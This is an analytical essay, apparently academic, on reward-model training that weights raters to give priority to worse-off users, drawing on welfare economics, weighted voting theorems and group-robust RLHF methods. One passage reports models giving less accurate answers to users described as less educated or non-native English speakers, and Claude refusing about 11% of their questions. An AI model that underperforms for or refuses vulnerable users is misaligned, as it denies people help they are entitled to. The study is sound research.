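Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) come closest to a score for a single response in *Safe for Whom?*. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, and recruited people with professional experience in those fields to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's language model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. Answers rated 5 ("safe") for a generic user were rated 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients and 5 or 6 for clients of low vulnerability.

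A rater who sees only a prompt and two responses, like the judge who knows nothing about the client, does not know who is asking, and giving her comparisons more weight does not change that. Developers also cannot rely on users to explain their circumstances. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to the prompt, choosing either those that professionals thought most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention, but neither choice fully closed the gap.

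These scores are still only a distant proxy for wellbeing. The clients were invented, and nobody followed the advice. The researchers did not formally validate the AI judge against human experts, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the gap. A safety score also measures the risk in advice, so it is a weak guide to how much good the advice might do.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, compared models' accuracy between groups of users by putting short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all since superseded. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions when the biography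 described someone who was both, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

Accuracy is an attractive measure of welfare because it is easy to check. But Rosenfeld and Xu show that maximising average accuracy amounts to maximising a welfare function in which a correct answer is worth the same to everybody, so a science question counts as much as a question about an appeal deadline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used mostly artificial biographies and did not measure any effects on real users.

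Studies of outcomes ask people how they are doing. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared people who talked with a chatbot with people who wrote about the same topics in a journal, and found that the chatbot conversations improved how happy people felt at that moment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a longer randomised trial of an app called Flourish among students, found that the app supported positive feelings such as calm but had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or anger. Whether the app raised wellbeing therefore depends on which feelings the measure includes, and a prioritarian may care most about the negative ones.

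Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, but only 439 returned for a second survey about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the study links to less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but without random assignment, they could not rule out that people whose lives were getting worse turned to AI companions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined platform data with a randomised trial to get around such problems, but still describes effects on wellbeing as hard to study, partly because emotions are so individual and researchers have little access to suitable data.

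These outcome studies all evaluate a product or a pattern of use. A reward model has to score one response against another, so a developer would still have to work out which of the thousands of responses a user received in a year helped or harmed them. The developer would also need to know who benefited, because an average gain of one point has a different prioritarian value if it went to people at 4 than if it went to people at 16.

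### The two approaches side by side

| | Compensatory voice weight | Prioritarian objective |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data enters | Raters' comparisons and group labels | Wellbeing estimates for users and anyone else the responses affect |
| What triggers extra weight | The rater belongs to a disadvantaged group | The person has a low level of wellbeing |
| Do stakes matter? | No, a trivial comparison counts as much as a vital one | Yes, the weight multiplies the size of the gain or loss |
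| Does the weight fall as people become better off? | Only if the developer lowers it | Yes, if the estimates are up to date |
| Differences within a group | Every member gets the same weight | Each person's own level sets her weight |
| Who makes the contestable judgment? | The developer picks the groups and the weight, and raters judge the responses | The developer picks the measure of wellbeing, the forecasting method and f |

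A developer may know only which group a user belongs to. If all members of a group gain equally, the group's prioritarian weight is the average of their slopes. Suppose half of group D is at 4 and half at 16, while everyone in group A is at 16. The square root then gives group D 1.5 times the weight of group A, which is too little for D's poorer members and too much for the rest. The developer would also have to recalculate the weight as the group's circumstances changed. Individual data would be more accurate, but it would give people a reason to exaggerate their hardship. Rosenfeld and Xu similarly warn that people may overstate how much they stand to gain if doing so gets them better treatment.

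### Who decides what is good for people?

Critics of the welfare approach object that it lets the developer decide what is good for people. Raters make their own choices, but a developer who relies on wellbeing estimates can overrule what everyone chose. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics of welfare economics have long objected to its reliance on a central planner and its need to compare utility between people.

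A prioritarian can reply that f settles how to trade one person's good against another's, and that each person can still define her own good. Adler and Decancq make this precise with their Deference Principle, which says that if a person prefers one situation to another, the measure of wellbeing must give the preferred situation a higher number. A planner who ranks the two the other way replaces her judgment about her life with the planner's own, which they regard as a violation of her autonomy. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey 2010), which also connects voting weights to prioritarian sums, adds that people have an interest in running their own lives and in being recognised as able to do so. On that view, a loss of control can itself count as a loss of wellbeing.

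The Deference Principle applies to a user's ranking of lives, and a user can prefer a response that leads to a life she doesn't want. The benefits claimant might prefer the sympathetic answer but care far more about keeping her home. A developer who trains the system to mention the appeal deadline respects her ranking of lives, even while overruling her preference between answers. This defence depends on the developer's forecast of how each answer would affect her life.

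Adler and Decancq also allow the planner to "launder" preferences, replacing what people want with what they would want if they were well informed and consistent. Some correction seems unavoidable, since a person who believes false news about a vaccine may prefer a situation she would reject if she knew the facts. But each correction gives some discretion back to the planner, and they leave open how much to correct.

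Giving disadvantaged raters more weight avoids only part of the objection. The developer still decides which groups are disadvantaged and how much more they should count, and the raters then choose for users they have never met. These raters do not ask the claimant what kind of life she wants, but the developer could find out by surveying users.

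## When do extra influence and priority to the worse off choose the same response?

A weighted vote can rank responses exactly as a prioritarian objective does, if each person's weight measures what she stands to gain or lose and everyone votes for her own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved this while arguing that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A developer would therefore need to weight each person by her stakes. Applying a single multiplier to a whole group is not equivalent, though it sometimes leads to the same choice.

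### The theorem

Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option x. The prioritarian objective ranks x above y if the sum of f(I(x)) over everyone is larger than the sum of f(I(y)), where f is again a rising, concave function. Now hold a vote between x and y in which each person's vote counts for

Weight = | f(I(x)) − f(I(y)) |

The bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, not its sign.

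To see why the vote agrees with the objective, write g for a person's f(I(x)) − f(I(y)). Because f rises, g is positive for anyone who is better off under x and negative for anyone who is better off under y. If people vote for their own interests, everyone with a positive g votes for x and adds g to its total. Everyone with a negative g votes for y and adds −g to its total. Subtracting one total from the other gives

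Total for x − total for y = Σ g = Σ f(I(x)) − Σ f(I(y))

So x wins the vote exactly when it has the higher prioritarian score.

These weights are set separately for each person and each pair of options. Someone may care a great deal about A versus B and hardly at all about B versus C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that giving her a medium weight throughout would misrepresent her in both votes. Setting the weights pair by pair also prevents the cycles that can occur in ordinary majority voting, where most people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the theorem's weights, each option has one score and the option with the higher score always wins.

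Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing the stakes this well would not reveal the best option and make the vote pointless, because stakes give the size of a person's interest but not its direction. A developer may know that an answer about stopped benefits matters far more to a claimant than to a salaried user, without knowing which of two answers serves the claimant better. The developer learns this from the claimant's choice, but still needs a rough idea of how well off the claimant is, because the weight depends on f. If f is the square root, a difference between 1 and 4 has a weight of 1, while the equally large difference between 13 and 16 has a weight of only 0.39.

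The theorem also holds for a reward model that compares two responses, because the response that wins more than half of the weighted comparisons gets the higher score. With three or more responses, the reward model fits one set of scores to all the pairs at once, and it can rank two closely matched responses in the wrong order even with the theorem's weights.

The theorem is awkward to apply literally to raters. A rater who will never use the finished system has no stake in its answers, so her weight is zero, while a user who has never rated anything has a stake but no vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow for trustees, who vote on behalf of people unable to represent themselves and take over their share of the power. If raters are trustees, their weights should be based on the users' stakes, and the developer should pick raters who understand those users' interests. The examples below assume,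 for simplicity, that a group's raters share the circumstances of its users.

### A fixed weight in three cases

Suppose group D makes up 20% of raters and users, group A makes up the other 80%, and the developer gives group D a voice weight of 5. Group D's raters always choose response y and group A's always choose z. The weighted comparisons come to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for y and 0.8 for z. Response y has 56% of the total, so the reward model scores it higher. That calculation contains nothing about wellbeing, so y wins in each of these cases:

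- Appeal: y explains how to challenge a decision to stop benefits, and z is a spending plan. Group D needs the appeal, and group A slightly prefers the plan.
- Refund: z explains how to claim a large tax refund that most of group A is owed, and y leaves it out. Group D finds the shorter answer a little easier to read.
- Reassurance: y says that the benefits office will probably sort things out, and z says to appeal now. Group D's raters like the comforting answer, but it leaves their group much worse off.

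The table gives each group's wellbeing under the two responses and the average of its square roots across all users.

| Case | Group D under y, z | Group A under y, z | Prioritarian score of y | Prioritarian score of z | Prioritarian choice | Choice with a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 4, 1 | 16, 17 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.60 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4.12 = 3.50 | y | y |
| Refund | 4, 3.9 | 9, 16 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.80 | 0.2 × 1.97 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.59 | z | y |
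| Reassurance | 1, 4 | 16, 16.5 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.40 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.06 = 3.65 | z | y |

In the appeal case, the voice weight and the prioritarian objective both select the appeal, the response group D prefers. This is the result supporters of the voice weight hope for. Equal weights would have selected the spending plan. A utilitarian would have chosen the plan too, because average wellbeing is 13.8 with the plan and 13.6 with the appeal.

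In the refund case, group D would lose almost nothing from the longer answer, z, and each member of group A would gain seven points. Under the theorem's weights, group D's votes therefore add up to only 0.005 and group A's to 0.8, so z wins easily. The voice weight is the same for group D's mild preference for a shorter answer as it was for the need to appeal.

No other fixed weight would get both cases right. Response y wins both if group D's weight is above 4, and z wins both if it is below 4. Any weight above 4 lets group D decide whenever the groups disagree. If both groups vote for their own interests, group D's choice matches the prioritarian objective only when y raises f for a member of group D more than four times as much as z raises it for a member of group A. The ratio is about 8 in the appeal case and about one fortieth in the refund case.

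The reassurance case is worse, because z is better for everyone. Equal weights would have chosen z, but the weight of 5 chooses y, and so do the theorem's own weights, by 0.20 to 0.05. Because group D has the most to lose, measuring the stakes accurately gives its votes the most weight, and its raters mistakenly vote for y, which harms their group.

### Small differences

Raters in those cases always make the same choice when shown the same pair of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their choices vary, and they vary more when the choice matters less to them. When the differences between responses are small, a voice weight therefore acts almost like a welfare weight.

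Suppose y is better than z for a rater by an amount d, which is negative if z is better. She chooses y with probability σ(d). Near zero, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with a slope of one quarter:

σ(d) ≈ 1/2 + d/4

At d = 0.5, the line gives 0.625 and the curve gives 0.622. Putting the line into the weighted share of comparisons that favour y gives

q = Σ w σ(d) / Σ w ≈ 1/2 + (1/4) × ( Σ w d / Σ w )

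The fitted score gap is the log-odds of q, and close to one half the log-odds are about 4 × (q − 1/2). The four cancels the quarter:

Score gap ≈ Σ w d / Σ w

The gap between two responses' reward scores is then approximately an average of the raters' utility gaps, weighted by their voice weights. To add priority for the worse off, the developer sets each rater's weight to f′(u), the slope of f at her level of wellbeing. The weighted sum of the utility gaps then approximates the difference in prioritarian score, so the response with the higher reward also has the higher prioritarian score, unless the two are almost tied.

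For example, suppose group D's wellbeing is 4, group A's is 16, and f is the square root. The slopes are 0.25 and 0.125, so group D's weight is twice group A's. Response y would raise group D's wellbeing by 0.3, and z would raise group A's by 0.1. Group D's raters choose y 57.4% of the time, and group A's do so 47.5% of the time. Without weights, y gets 49.5% of the comparisons and loses, but a weight of 2 on group D raises its share to 50.8%, so it wins. Response y also scores higher on the prioritarian objective, since it adds 0.015 to the average square root of wellbeing and z adds 0.010.

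This is the best case for reading a voice weight as priority for the worse off. It requires that the utilities behind the choices be gains in wellbeing, on a scale common to all raters, and that the developer know how well off each rater is. The match also holds only while the gaps stay small.

### Large gaps, mixed groups and judgments about others

The logistic curve flattens for larger gaps. With the weight still at 2, suppose y would lift group D from 4 to 16, while z would lift group A from 16 to 17.2. The prioritarian objective strongly favours y, which adds 0.40 to the average square root, compared with 0.12 for z. Group D's raters choose y almost every time, but group A's choose z 77% of the time, so y wins only 48.8% of the weighted comparisons. Once group A's gap exceeds 1.10, no benefit to group D is large enough for y to win at this weight, because y would lose even if group D's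 raters chose it every time. The slope of the square root is also a poor guide to changes this large. Using the slope at 4, a rise of 12 points would add 3 to the square root, but it actually adds only 2.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this flattening can cost. They put every utility between 0 and 1. Let k stand for how decisively people choose, so that a rater picks y over z with probability σ(k × gap). If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method of combining the comparisons can rule out choosing a response whose average utility is smaller than the best one's by a factor of

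(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

When k is close to zero, the factor is close to 1 and almost nothing is lost, which agrees with the straight-line approximation. The factor is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.5 at k = 5, and 5 at k = 10.

Their proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. With k at 5, suppose 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one response and everyone else gets 0 from it. Every other response gives the majority 0.01 and the minority 0. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's faint one, so raters split evenly on every pair. The minority's preferred response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the developer can't identify it from the pooled comparisons. If the developer knew which raters belonged to the minority, any voice weight above 1 would break the tie in favour of that response. This is a good reason to record raters' groups, though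 the refund case shows that the same weight can favour the wrong response on another prompt.

Standard reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. If the developer sets no limit on drift from the original system, the factor can be larger than the one above, but never more than its square. With such a limit, the loss can grow exponentially in k when the mix of responses raters compare is very different from the mix the system produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies that mismatch in more detail for training that caps the rewards. It calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", but even a perfect one would give no priority to the worse off.

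A different problem arises when a group's members are not equally well off, even if every gap is small. Suppose half of group D is at 4 and half at 16. Response y would raise the poorer half by 0.3, z would raise the better-off half by 0.4, and group A is indifferent. Response y is better under the prioritarian objective. But a group weight multiplies both halves' comparisons by the same number, so z wins at every weight. A compensatory weight cannot give priority to the worse-off members within the group it is meant to help, and it may lead to the response that the better-off members prefer.

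The derivation also fails if raters are choosing for someone else, and we cannot tell from their comparisons whether they are. Suppose a rater at 4 is judging which answer would be better for a user at 16. Her slope weight of 0.25 reflects her own hardship, but the gain it multiplies goes to the user, whose weight should be 0.125.

Concern for others can still improve the result of a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect voters who care about the social good to add to the majority for good options. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give this some mathematical support in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*. In their model, having voters weigh the common good alongside their own interests substantially reduces the worst-case loss of welfare under several voting rules. So raters who think about other people may choose well, but the derivation no longer justifies weighting them by their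 own level of wellbeing.

### How badly a fixed weight can do

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, describe a referendum on allowing taller buildings to provide affordable housing. Renters at risk of losing their homes make up 10% of residents, and the proposal is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90% own homes, and each would gain 1 if the city rejected it. Accepting is worth 10 per resident on average and rejecting 0.9, but the proposal loses 90% to 10%.

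Pooled training would treat the renters a little better than a referendum. In the lottery described by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the renters would get their way 10% of the time, for an average of 1.81 per resident, compared with 5.45 from a coin toss. A voice weight of 5 would let the renters decide 36% of the time and raise the average to 4.15. The weight would have to exceed 9 to do better than the coin toss.

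Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights avoids this problem. Whatever chance the lottery gives each rater, the welfare it achieves can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, depending on the raters' preferences. The result requires choices that vary in at least two respects and a welfare measure that counts more than one person. In the typical bad case, a few people have very strong preferences and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Raising the minority's weight would fix the housing example, but the new weights would fail for some other set of preferences.

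The same researchers looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. It did not generally arise, and the lottery lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. These results are reassuring about how firmly people disagree, but less so about how much they have at stake, because utilities inferred from choices do not measure that. In three of the four domains, participants were also deciding what should happen to other people.

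### Weights proportional to stakes

Flanigan and colleagues study the remedy of weighting each voter by her stakes. In the housing example, the renters' votes then add up to 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the homeowners' to 0.9, so the city accepts the proposal. Fleurbaey had already shown that this kind of weighting helps when there are two options. With more than two options, each voter has a single stake for the whole vote, such as the gap in utility between her best and worst options. If the option with the most weighted first choices wins, its total utility is at least 1/m of the highest total utility among the m options. Without information about stakes, no deterministic rule can guarantee any positive fraction of that highest total.

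A single number per voter still omits how much each voter values the responses between their best and worst. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite response and all rank an eleventh response second. The eleventh might be almost as good as the favourite for everyone, which would make its total value nearly ten times that of any favourite, or it might be almost worthless. Both cases have the same rankings and the same gap between each person's best and worst response. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights would differ between the two cases because they measure the stakes on each pair of responses. The choice of voting rule matters too. If raters always follow their rankings, the Borda count, which reward models imitate, puts the eleventh response first even when it is almost worthless to everyone.

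Rough estimates of stakes are often good enough. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if a developer overestimates some voters' stakes by up to a factor of δ, the worst-case loss grows by at most the same factor. The renters would still win if the city estimated their stakes at 10 times the homeowners' rather than the true 100 times. The organisers of an Australian deliberative poll about reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people calculated nothing, but gave Indigenous participants more than their population share of places in some discussion groups because the decision affected them so much.

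All these guarantees concern total utility. To give priority to the worse off, a developer would have to apply f before measuring the stakes, as in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem.

Measuring stakes is hard even without that step. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theory of who should have authority over shared decisions, warns that a person may have several kinds of interest at stake with no common scale, and that estimates in money can miss dignity, rights or irreversible harm. It recommends that designers check whether other plausible scales would change the outcome. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that voters do best by voting sincerely once the weights are fixed, so any incentive to exaggerate would affect how people report their stakes, not how they vote.

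Flanigan and colleagues suggest letting people reveal their stakes by dividing a limited budget of influence across several votes. Each vote uses up budget in proportion to the square of its weight. Under some simplifying assumptions, voters then do best by weighting their votes in proportion to their stakes. A rater with stakes of 3 on benefits questions, 4 on health questions and none on birthday poems would give them weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. This fixes one flaw of a uniform group weight, which amplifies a rater's views on everything. But because everyone has the same budget, the method undercounts people with more at stake overall, who may include many disadvantaged people.

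### Votes that leave the voters worse off

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use the distinction between the size and the direction of an interest to criticize Brighouse and Fleurbaey. If the weights depend only on size, nothing ensures that people will use their extra votes to improve their position. They imagine a disadvantaged voter with a mistaken view of social justice, whose extra votes help to elect a president whose policies make him worse off. He therefore gets even more votes at the next election, which makes the president more likely to win again.

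The reassurance case could start the same loop. Group D ends up at 1 instead of 4, which raises the slope of the square root from 0.25 to 0.5. A developer who updates the slope weights would then double the influence of the raters whose choices caused this loss. A fixed voice weight stays the same unless the developer changes it, but raising it whenever the group is still doing badly would have the same result.

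Angell and Huseby also argue that such weights override people's autonomy, partly because they think the weights give badly off people a large say in decisions that barely affect them. The theorem's weights do not do this, and the description fits a fixed voice weight much better. Under the square root, for example, a person who would fall from 16 to 9 gets about 77 times the weight of one who would fall from 15 to 14.9.

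Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that people can vote against their own interests. If the mistake is about facts, they recommend well-designed deliberation before the vote. For raters, the equivalent might be to explain what happens to claimants who miss an appeal deadline, which could be enough to change group D's choices in the reassurance case. Mistakes about what is good for oneself are harder to handle, since a person's interests depend partly on her own view of what matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey single out women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position but, as Angell and Huseby point out, they do not resolve how a democracy should respond.

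A better reply is that equal weights offer no guarantee either, so extra weight should be judged against them. Raising group D's weight makes the response that is better for group D more likely to win if group D's raters choose it more often than group A's raters do. This condition is easy to meet when the groups' interests conflict. If group A's raters choose that response only 10% of the time and group D's raters choose it 30% of the time, extra weight on group D helps, even though its raters are usually wrong. The condition is much harder to meet when the groups' interests coincide, because group A's raters, choosing for themselves, also tend to choose what is good for group D. In the reassurance case they did so every time, so extra weight on group D could only do harm.

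The objection is therefore strongest where both groups need the same thing, such as correct information about a deadline, and weakest where helping one group makes the other worse off. Angell and Huseby conclude that a defender of extra votes for the worse off would have to know which option serves people's interests. A developer who knew this for every comparison would not need raters. But a developer who knew it only for a sample of comparisons, by checking what actually helps group D's members, could use that sample to learn which group chooses better for them.

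## What do fairness methods for groups give priority to?

A developer who does not know how much weight a group needs can use an algorithm that adjusts the weight during training. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several methods that track each group's training loss or learned reward and shift weight towards the group doing worst on that measure. The extra weight can fall again once the group catches up, whereas a fixed voice weight stays the same unless someone changes it. In this respect the methods resemble priority for the worse off, but neither training loss nor learned reward measures how well people's lives are going.

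### The group whose choices the model predicts worst

An ordinary loss averages over all comparisons, so a model can fit a small group badly at little cost. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead compute the average loss separately for each group and minimise the largest:

Loss to minimise = the largest of ( Loss₁, Loss₂, …, Loss_K )

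They solve this as a game between two players. One chooses group weights that add up to 1 to maximize the weighted sum of the groups' losses, and the other adjusts the model to minimize that sum. At each step, the algorithm samples a comparison from the data, raises the weight of that comparison's group by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights, and updates the model using the group's new weight. It also scales up the losses of groups with little data so that they do not fall behind just because they are small.

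Group Robust Preference Optimization builds on Direct Preference Optimization and adds the rater's group to the prompt. The model can therefore learn to answer each group differently, provided that the prompt also includes the user's group when the model is in use. Groups then compete for the model's limited capacity rather than over a single shared answer.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. The method lowered the loss for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with the same training without group weights. Most of the extra weight went to two countries whose popular answers the model had recognised poorly from the start. These were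 Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries. Japan is the richest of the five and supplied the most data.

The paper describes the result as better alignment for "the most disadvantaged groups", but a group can have a high loss for two different reasons. The first is that the model may have learned little about the group's preferences. This puts the group's members at a disadvantage when they use the system, and extra weight can help to correct it. The second is that the group's choices may be hard for any model to predict, because its raters disagree with one another, work in a hurry or hardly care which response wins. No model can get its loss below about 0.33 per comparison for a group that makes the same choice 90% of the time, or below about 0.69 for a group that splits evenly.

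Suppose that 90% of group D's raters and 60% of group A's prefer the answer about appealing to the spending plan, and that the model must give both groups the same scores. At any prediction above 50%, group A has the higher loss. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest when the model predicts 60%, group A's own rate. The method puts all its weight on group A, although group D has the clearer preference.

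If the groups favour opposite responses, the largest group loss is lowest when the model predicts 50%. In the earlier example, where 90% of group D and 40% of group A preferred the appeal, the method reaches 50% by giving group D 20% of the weight, the same share it had without any correction.

The survey experiment avoids the problem of noisy choices by keeping only each country's most popular answer, so a country that split 51 to 49 looks unanimous. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group may lower average performance, and that the method offers little when groups are the same size and equally easy to learn. But in simulations with two equally large groups that had different preferences, the method reduced the worst group's loss, while correcting for representation by weighting groups by size changed nothing.

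### The group with the lowest learned reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the groups' learned preferences instead of the model's errors to decide which group gets priority. They train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons. At each step of reinforcement learning, the algorithm calculates the average reward that each group's model gives to the system's current responses, then trains the system only on the rewards of the group with the lowest average. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

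The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. The algorithm can assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. The resulting groups contain people with similar tastes. A destitute rater and a wealthy one who both like short answers would end up in the same group, and extra weight on that group would apply equally to both.

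The first experiments all used simulated raters. In one, 80% wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. A system trained with a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters with different tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the two groups were equally large. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

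The finished systems showed the same pattern. By the minority's standards, a system trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward model beat the original model 45% of the time, and one trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat it 60% of the time. By the majority's standards, the win rate did not fall with MaxMin-RLHF. It was 57.5%, compared with 55% for the single reward model. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, using only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The two groups' tastes were compatible, because a review can be both positive and short. The benefits examples are harder, since some force a choice between the groups.

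Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation the method needs and making it more reliable. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train and computationally demanding, because it requires several reward models and has to balance competing aims. The paper proposes training systems separately and then mixing them.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a group with few raters gets an inaccurate reward model, so training for that group's reward may not give its members what they want. This problem matters more for disadvantaged groups. When the researchers repeated the film-review experiment, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

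Their remedy is to learn one part of the reward model from everybody's comparisons and add a small part for each group. They still train the system for the group with the lowest reward. They tested this on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the simulated minority wanted step-by-step explanations and the majority wanted brevity. The table shows how well the finished systems satisfied the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the result for the same objective when the algorithm was given everyone's true preferences.

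| Task | Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF | True preferences known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Maths | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Maths | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Maths | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

Borrowing from the majority's data helped most when the minority had very little of its own. On the maths problems, it did harm once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the shared part reflected what the majority wanted. This trade-off is difficult for a group such as benefits claimants, because a model can easily learn what they have in common with other raters from those raters' data, but it still has to learn what only claimants know, such as how strict an appeal deadline is, from their own few comparisons.

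Mukherjee and colleagues also state in a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own ideal system would spread its answers most evenly over the possible responses. This is the group with the weakest preferences, much like the group that Group Robust Preference Optimization favoured in the 90% and 60% example. The lemma can hold only under some convention about where each group's rewards start, because adding 5 to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing how evenly that group's ideal system would spread its answers.

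Even with such a convention, finding the lowest group takes data. The number of comparisons their proof requires grows roughly sixteenfold each time the difference between the two least decisive groups halves.

### Softer forms of priority

Always training for the lowest group is the most extreme form of priority. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study it alongside two alternatives in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They learn a separate reward function for each group, with a part that all groups share. Let V be the average learned reward a group gets from the system.

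| Objective | What it maximises | How much a small gain to a group counts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The average of the groups' V | The same for every group |
| Nash | The geometric mean of the groups' V | In proportion to 1/V |
| Egalitarian | The smallest V | Only if the group has the smallest V |

Maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the sum of log V. The Nash objective is therefore the prioritarian formula with a logarithm, applied to groups' learned rewards instead of people's wellbeing. If group D's average reward is 2 and group A's is 6, a small gain to group D counts three times as much as an equal gain to group A. This extra weight shrinks as group D's reward rises.

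Zhong and colleagues give an example in which keeping the groups separate matters. Half the population gets rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 from three responses, and the other half gets 0, 0.5 and 1. If a developer pools their comparisons, preferences are evenly split on every pair of responses, so a single reward model cannot show that the second response is a compromise. With separate reward functions, the Nash and egalitarian objectives both select that response because it gives each half 0.5. The utilitarian objective ranks all three equally because they have the same average reward.

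In this approach, a group's priority also depends on how much the developer knows about it. To guard against errors, Zhong and colleagues evaluate each candidate system using the least favourable rewards that are plausible given the data. A group whose comparisons cover the relevant prompts poorly will tend to get a low reward estimate, which gives it more weight under the Nash objective. This caution may help groups that developers have neglected, but it would help a wealthy group with sparse data just as much.

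### Rewards without a common scale

The Nash and egalitarian objectives compare the levels of different groups' rewards, but raters' comparisons cannot determine those levels. Zhong and colleagues deal with this by adding the same fixed constant to every group's rewards. They point out that the constant cancels out of every comparison, yet a different constant may change which system is best.

The earlier example, where 90% of group D and 40% of group A prefer the appeal, shows how much can depend on such constants. Suppose each group has its own reward model and the developer centres each model's scores on zero. Group D's model gives the appeal 1.10 and the spending plan −1.10, and group A's gives them −0.20 and 0.20. If the system must give everyone the same answer, the egalitarian objective selects the appeal, because its lowest reward is −0.20 and the plan's is −1.10.

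If we add 5 to both of group D's scores, its reward model predicts the same choices as before, but group A has the lowest reward whichever answer the system gives. The egalitarian objective now selects the plan. The algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues describe directly compares the average rewards from separately trained models, so which group it treats as worst off can depend on the arbitrary level of each model's scores after training.

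The problem remains even if the developer adds the same constant to every group's rewards. Suppose one response gives group D a reward of 3 and group A a reward of 5, while another gives them 1 and 9. For two groups of equal weight, the Nash objective selects the response with the larger product, which is the first (15 against 9). If the developer adds 10 to all four rewards, the products become 195 and 209, and the objective selects the second response. The larger the constant, the more closely the Nash objective follows the utilitarian average. The worse-off group's priority therefore depends on a constant that the developer cannot infer from comparisons.

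The unit of each group's rewards is uncertain too, because it depends on how consistently the group's raters choose. A developer could put the groups on one scale by setting each group's worst response to 0 and its best to 1, but this assumes that every group has the same amount at stake overall. That assumption is especially likely to be wrong for people who could lose their homes.

### Welfare floors

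Wojtowicz and colleagues give up less average welfare. They maximise the weighted average of people's welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below a set minimum. Welfare here is again the gain over a coin toss, inferred from people's choices.

They prove that the best system under such floors is also a best system for an ordinary weighted average in which each person's weight is

Effective weight = w + η

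Here w is the person's original welfare weight, and η is an extra weight that is never negative and is zero for anyone whose welfare is above the floor. The optimisation finds η, so the developer chooses only the floor.

Suppose that group D makes up 20% of users and group A 80%. The appeal is better than the spending plan by 2 for each member of group D and worse by 1 for each member of group A. Always giving the plan produces the highest average, 0.20, with group D at −1 and group A at 0.5. With a floor of −0.5, the system has to give the appeal a quarter of the time. Group D rises to −0.5, group A falls to 0.25, and the average falls to 0.10.

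The floor has the same effect as raising group D's weight from 0.2 to 0.4. At that weight, the two groups' interests balance exactly, and the floor determines how often each answer appears. The extra weight of 0.2 is also the rate at which the average falls as the floor rises, so raising the floor by another 0.1 would lower the average by 0.02. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rate stays the same or increases as the floors rise together in fixed proportions.

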